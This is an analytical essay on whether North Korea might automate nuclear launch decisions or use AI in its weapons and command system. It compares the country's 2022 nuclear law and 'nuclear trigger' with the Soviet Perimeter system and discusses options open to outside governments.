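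North Korea's own English-language account of its Ninth Party Congress, Pictorial Korea's *Democratic People's Republic of Korea Special Issue* (2026), lists "various AI unmanned attack systems" among planned weapons. It also lists intercontinental missiles, better reconnaissance satellites, and equipment for attacking enemy satellites and paralysing command centres. In 38 North's *Expert Takes on North Korea's Ninth Party Congress* (2026), the former State Department official Vann Van Diepen suggests that the AI systems probably include drones. That would fit Kim Jong Un's priorities in March 2025, when, according to Reuters' *North Korea leader Kim Jong Un touts AI suicide drones, early-warning aircraft*, he watched a test of AI-equipped attack drones and said unmanned equipment and AI should come first in modernising the armed forces.

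The defence passage in the account does not link AI to nuclear command. This is only weak evidence that no link exists, because state media published only a summary of Kim's report. The congress also approved "secret weapons" that it did not name.

A different nuclear system, *Haekpangasoe* ("nuclear trigger"), featured more prominently at the congress. According to Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Threatening the South with a 'Nuclear Trigger'*, it connects a button in Kim's office with tactical nuclear units on the eastern, central and western fronts. *North Korea Seeks Nuclear Recognition for U.S. Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the congress planned to activate and test the system. It is therefore further along than anything in the Daily NK report.

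An article in The Diplomat, *North Korea Codifies Nuclear Statehood and Hostile 'Two-State' Relations* (2026), interprets the name as a sign of a "more automated" command structure. But a link that carries Kim's order to a launcher within seconds automates only the delivery, which needs radios, encryption and computers but not machine learning. The official account describes using nuclear forces "according to our judgement and purpose", which suggests that people would still decide whether to use them.

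The trigger could still make later automation easier. Once a fast electronic link runs from Kim's office to the launchers, engineers could add software that sends an order under preset conditions. Foreign governments would find that change very hard to detect.

### Kim's dilemma

Kim has an obvious reason to want retaliation that does not depend on him. South Korea's "Kill Chain" and "Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation" plans call for precision strikes on North Korean missile launchers and leaders. If only Kim can order a nuclear strike, an enemy might disable the whole arsenal by killing him or cutting his communications. But letting others order one would give potential rivals control of the country's most powerful weapons.

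*North Korean Nuclear Command and Control* (Smith and Bernstein, 2022) draws on interviews with more than 20 specialists to set out five ways he could deal with this problem.

| Model | How a strike could happen without Kim | Main drawback for him |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Forces carry out an order he prepared in advance | Nobody can adapt the plan |
| Devolution | A chosen successor takes command | The successor could become a rival |
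| Delegation | Commanders settle the details of a strike he has already ordered | He might die before ordering it |
| Pre-delegation | Commanders may launch under conditions he set | They might launch by mistake |
| Hybrid | Front-line units receive some authority; long-range missiles wait for his order | Rival factions could end up with nuclear weapons |

Smith and Bernstein describe an "automatic" launch in which people, not a computer, make the decision. Kim could send a recorded or programmed order if he feared an attack was about to remove him from command, and officers would then fire the available weapons at targets chosen earlier.

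The 2022 nuclear law came out weeks after their study. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) judges the law closest to the automatic model, because the strike would follow a plan "decided in advance". But the law also says that a command organisation, whose members Kim appoints, will assist him from the decision to its execution. 38 North takes this as a sign of humans in the loop, but admits that outsiders don't know how the two provisions fit together. If officers simply carried out the recorded order, they would be present but have little control over the decision.

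Analysts disagree about how much the 2026 constitution changed. The Institute for the Study of War calls it North Korea's first mention of delegating nuclear command. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) argues that the constitution probably changes nothing in practice, because such arrangements have most likely existed for years and appear in the 2022 law. The first view fits the published wording better, since carrying out Kim's plan is different from being authorized to make a new decision. The second may still be right about practice, which outsiders cannot see.

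Vu goes further and says North Korea has already pre-delegated launch authority to field commanders. Article 89 does not establish this, because it allows Kim to delegate to a central organisation but does not say that he has. However, new weapons may push him towards delegating to field commanders. Kelly, a professor at Pusan National University, argues that the 50 nuclear-capable rocket launchers unveiled in February 2026 require a shift towards delegated control. Short-range launchers near the front could lose contact with Pyongyang early in a war.

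The American and Israeli attacks that killed much of Iran's leadership have probably sharpened Kim's fears. Andrei Lankov, a historian of North Korea quoted by The News, calls them "the wake-up call". They may help explain the constitutional change of March 2026, but they cannot explain a law from 2022. Lankov says automatic retaliation may already have been policy.

AI might ease Kim's dilemma, because a machine has no ambition to replace him and enemies could not persuade it to hold fire by offering it safety in exile, as Smith and Bernstein suggest trying with a human successor. The Daily NK report therefore fits one strand of North Korean doctrine, but it fits less well with Kim's wish for absolute control. An AI with launch authority could start a war against his wishes while he was still alive, and he would have to trust the engineers who maintained it. Most of the specialists Smith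 and Bernstein interviewed doubted that a fully automated "dead hand" would be viable for North Korea, though the study does not rule it out.

Smith and Bernstein expect that under an automatic model, North Korea would keep warheads and missiles at separate sites, under separate organisations, which would stop software from launching them by itself. Submarines on patrol would lack this safeguard. Some interviewees suggested that a captain might have orders to fire unless a "no-go" message arrived within a set time, in which case a broken radio could start a nuclear war even without AI.

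### Chips, power and data

Vu doubts that North Korea can build reliable military AI. It has capable programmers, including its hackers, but export controls keep it from getting enough advanced chips for large-scale training, despite some smuggling. In 2024 it generated only 4.2% as much electricity as South Korea, which he considers too little to power the necessary data centres.

These limits would prevent North Korea from training a model to rival the best American ones, but a military tool can be much smaller. South Korea generates about 600 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and North Korea generates 4.2% of that, about 25 terawatt-hours, or nearly 3 gigawatts on average. A thousand advanced chips and their cooling might use 1.5 megawatts, about 0.05% of North Korea's supply. North Korea could also adapt a model that a foreign developer had released for download, which takes far less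 computing than training a new one.

Training data is a more serious obstacle. Vu expects North Korea to train its AI partly on battlefield data from Russia's war in Ukraine, if Russia shares it. That data might help a drone recognise a tank, but it would be much less useful to the navy, air force or nuclear forces, which would have to rely on simulations. A war in Korea would probably also differ from the one in Ukraine, since Seoul is only 50 kilometres from the border and fighting could escalate much faster.

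North Korea also has few sensors to supply an AI with current information. It launched its Malligyong-1 reconnaissance satellite in November 2023, but nobody has independently verified what it can do, and an attempt to launch another failed in May 2024. One source in Daily NK's satellite report said the country's system works with delayed data. An AI that received an image several hours late could not reliably tell whether an attack was under way.

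Vu worries most about an AI that retaliates when it loses contact with the leadership, because it might mistake a communications failure for a strike on Kim. For example, a system might be set to launch if headquarters has been silent for six hours and ground sensors have detected a large explosion. A power cut and an accident at an ammunition depot could meet both conditions. A more capable model would not necessarily help, because the system would still lack information about whether Kim was alive and able to give orders.

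North Korea could therefore probably build a dangerous automatic trigger more easily than a reliable one. An unreliable trigger would need only a timer, a few sensors and a radio link. The country's shortage of chips makes an advanced AI commander unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against simple automation.

Vu recommends that North Korea limit AI to tactical uses for now and always involve people in any decision to launch nuclear weapons. He accepts that AI for early warning and target identification could improve the country's nuclear forces if it only supplemented human decisions. But because North Korea's sensors are poor, even AI that only advised could give Kim false confidence in a warning.

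### AI in a missile or torpedo

In October 2026, North Korea claimed to have put AI in two weapons. The first was a missile tested on 3 October. Aviation Week's *North Korea Claims 'AI-Enabled' Hypersonic Missile Capability* reports the claim that AI altered the missile's flight path at low altitude. The second was a high-speed torpedo called Zam-2.0. According to ABC News' *North Korea says it tested new torpedo system with AI capabilities* (2026), state media said the torpedo used AI to detect targets and guide itself, but did not explain what "AI" meant.

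These claims describe tests, a later stage of development than the planning order Daily NK reported. They are also official, although South Korea's military often accuses the North of exaggerating its technology. According to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News, some experts think North Korea is probably improving its guidance software but doubt that its weapons can choose targets on their own. Conventional guidance software can also change a missile's course, so a manoeuvre seen on radar would not prove that the missile used machine learning.

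Even if the claims are true, they reveal little about nuclear command. Guidance software steers a missile after someone has decided to fire it, whereas AI in command could influence or make that decision. North Korea could have missiles that steer around defences and still require Kim's personal order to launch them, and an automatic launch system could use missiles with 1960s guidance.

Guidance AI would affect human control more if it let a nuclear missile choose a new target in flight. Kim might then order a strike on an airbase, and the missile might hit a city instead. None of the October claims describes this. A more immediate concern is that manoeuvring missiles are harder to track and intercept, which may tempt South Korea and Japan to automate more of their own defences.

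### How Perimeter is said to work

News reports about automated nuclear command often compare it with Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand", which entered service in the mid-1980s. In the usual account, it works in five steps:

1. During a crisis, the leadership switches the system on.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shocks and radiation.
3. The system checks whether its links to the General Staff still work. If they do, it waits.
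4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. The officers launch special rockets, which broadcast firing orders to nuclear missiles as they fly across the country.

In this version, people decide when to switch the system on and whether to launch the rockets. But the officers in the bunker would know little more than that the sensors had indicated explosions and that they had lost contact with Moscow, and they could hardly call anyone to ask why. They would be in the loop, but they probably would not have effective control.

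The evidence for Perimeter is incomplete but much better than the evidence for an AI-run North Korean system. Bruce Blair made Perimeter widely known in the West in 1993, and Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on it, later described it in detail. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper it was still on duty. Yarynich said Soviet leaders had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it, but according to some other accounts the system can operate without the duty officers. There is little reliable public information about how Russia has modernised it or whether it now uses AI.

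Perimeter resembles North Korea's 2022 law in that both promise retaliation after a strike on the leadership. The conditions for launching are very different.

| | Perimeter, in the usual account | North Korea's 2022 law |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Nuclear explosions and lost contact with the General Staff | An attack that endangers the nuclear command system |
| Could a conventional attack be enough? | Not by itself | Yes |
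| Last human step | Duty officers launch the command rockets | Unclear |
| Main evidence | Former insiders and a Russian commander | The law itself |

Perimeter's threshold required nuclear weapons to explode. The North Korean threshold is more dangerous because an enemy might bomb a command post or jam its radios without meaning to start a nuclear war.

Defenders of Perimeter argue that it made a hasty launch less likely because a Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning could wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. Kim could make a similar argument for an automatic plan. It would be more convincing if his forces could survive a first strike, since an order to retaliate is useless if the missiles have been destroyed. 38 North warns that if Kim doubted his system would work in a war, he might feel pressure to use his weapons before he lost them.

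Perimeter also shows that a state can partly automate retaliation without modern AI. A report that covers only AI could miss such a system. Commentators can also mistake a proposal for a programme, as when they treat the idea of an American "dead hand" as official policy.

### What outsiders can do

Most measures that work between cooperative states are unavailable here. Vu wants any future arms-control deal to specify how North Korea would ensure AI never had sole authority to launch. But the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update* (2026) judges North Korea unlikely to accept talks based on a nuclear freeze and arms control. Kim says he could get on well with Washington if it respected North Korea's nuclear status, which American and South Korean governments have long refused to do.

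Kim would have to concede less to make a statement about human control than to accept a freeze. North Korea's law already gives him "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons, so he could promise that no machine would exercise those powers and still keep all his warheads. He might still refuse, because a threat of automatic retaliation may discourage attacks on him. China or Russia would have a better chance than Washington of persuading him, and a request from either would not require the United States to recognise North Korea as a nuclear state.

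The United States and South Korea can also change their own statements and actions. Smith and Bernstein suggest that threatening to end the regime after any nuclear use may encourage Kim to keep control of the decision for as long as possible, while talk of pre-emptive strikes may encourage him to delegate or to fire early. They think the allies might prefer the automatic model, combined with a plan to use nuclear weapons only late in a war, because it carries the least risk of accidents or unintended escalation. That preference makes sense only if Kim himself, rather than software, sends the prepared order.

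South Korea is unlikely to abandon its plans to strike North Korean launchers and leaders, which it regards as essential to its defence. But it could stop publicising exercises that simulate killing Kim without losing much military capability, although some officials would argue that the publicity helps to deter him.

The allies should be especially careful about attacking North Korean communications. Smith and Bernstein list early attacks on communication lines as a way to stop Kim from delegating launch authority. If his forces had orders to retaliate when they lost contact, such an attack could trigger the launch it was meant to prevent. Planners have reason to take this risk seriously even if they doubt the Daily NK report, because North Korea already threatened in its 2022 law to strike automatically if an attack endangers its command system.

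Export controls can slow the development of large AI systems but cannot stop North Korea from building a simple trigger. Intelligence agencies would learn more by watching how it handles its weapons. If crews began keeping warheads on missiles in peacetime, or armed submarines started regular patrols, an automatic order could take effect much faster. Exercises in which missile units practised firing after losing contact with Pyongyang would also be a warning sign. Han (2026) says in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* that the country's existing nuclear drills demonstrate skill in authenticating orders. Analysts could therefore look for exercises that leave out this step.

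Governments also need to describe their findings carefully. Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments suggest that automated nuclear threats may be more believable than ordinary ones, so Kim could benefit if others believed he had a dead hand, even if he did not. An exaggerated report could also persuade South Korea that it must strike North Korean launchers sooner in a crisis. Officials should therefore describe the August 2025 order as an alleged instruction to make plans, unless they have better evidence that North Korea has carried it out.
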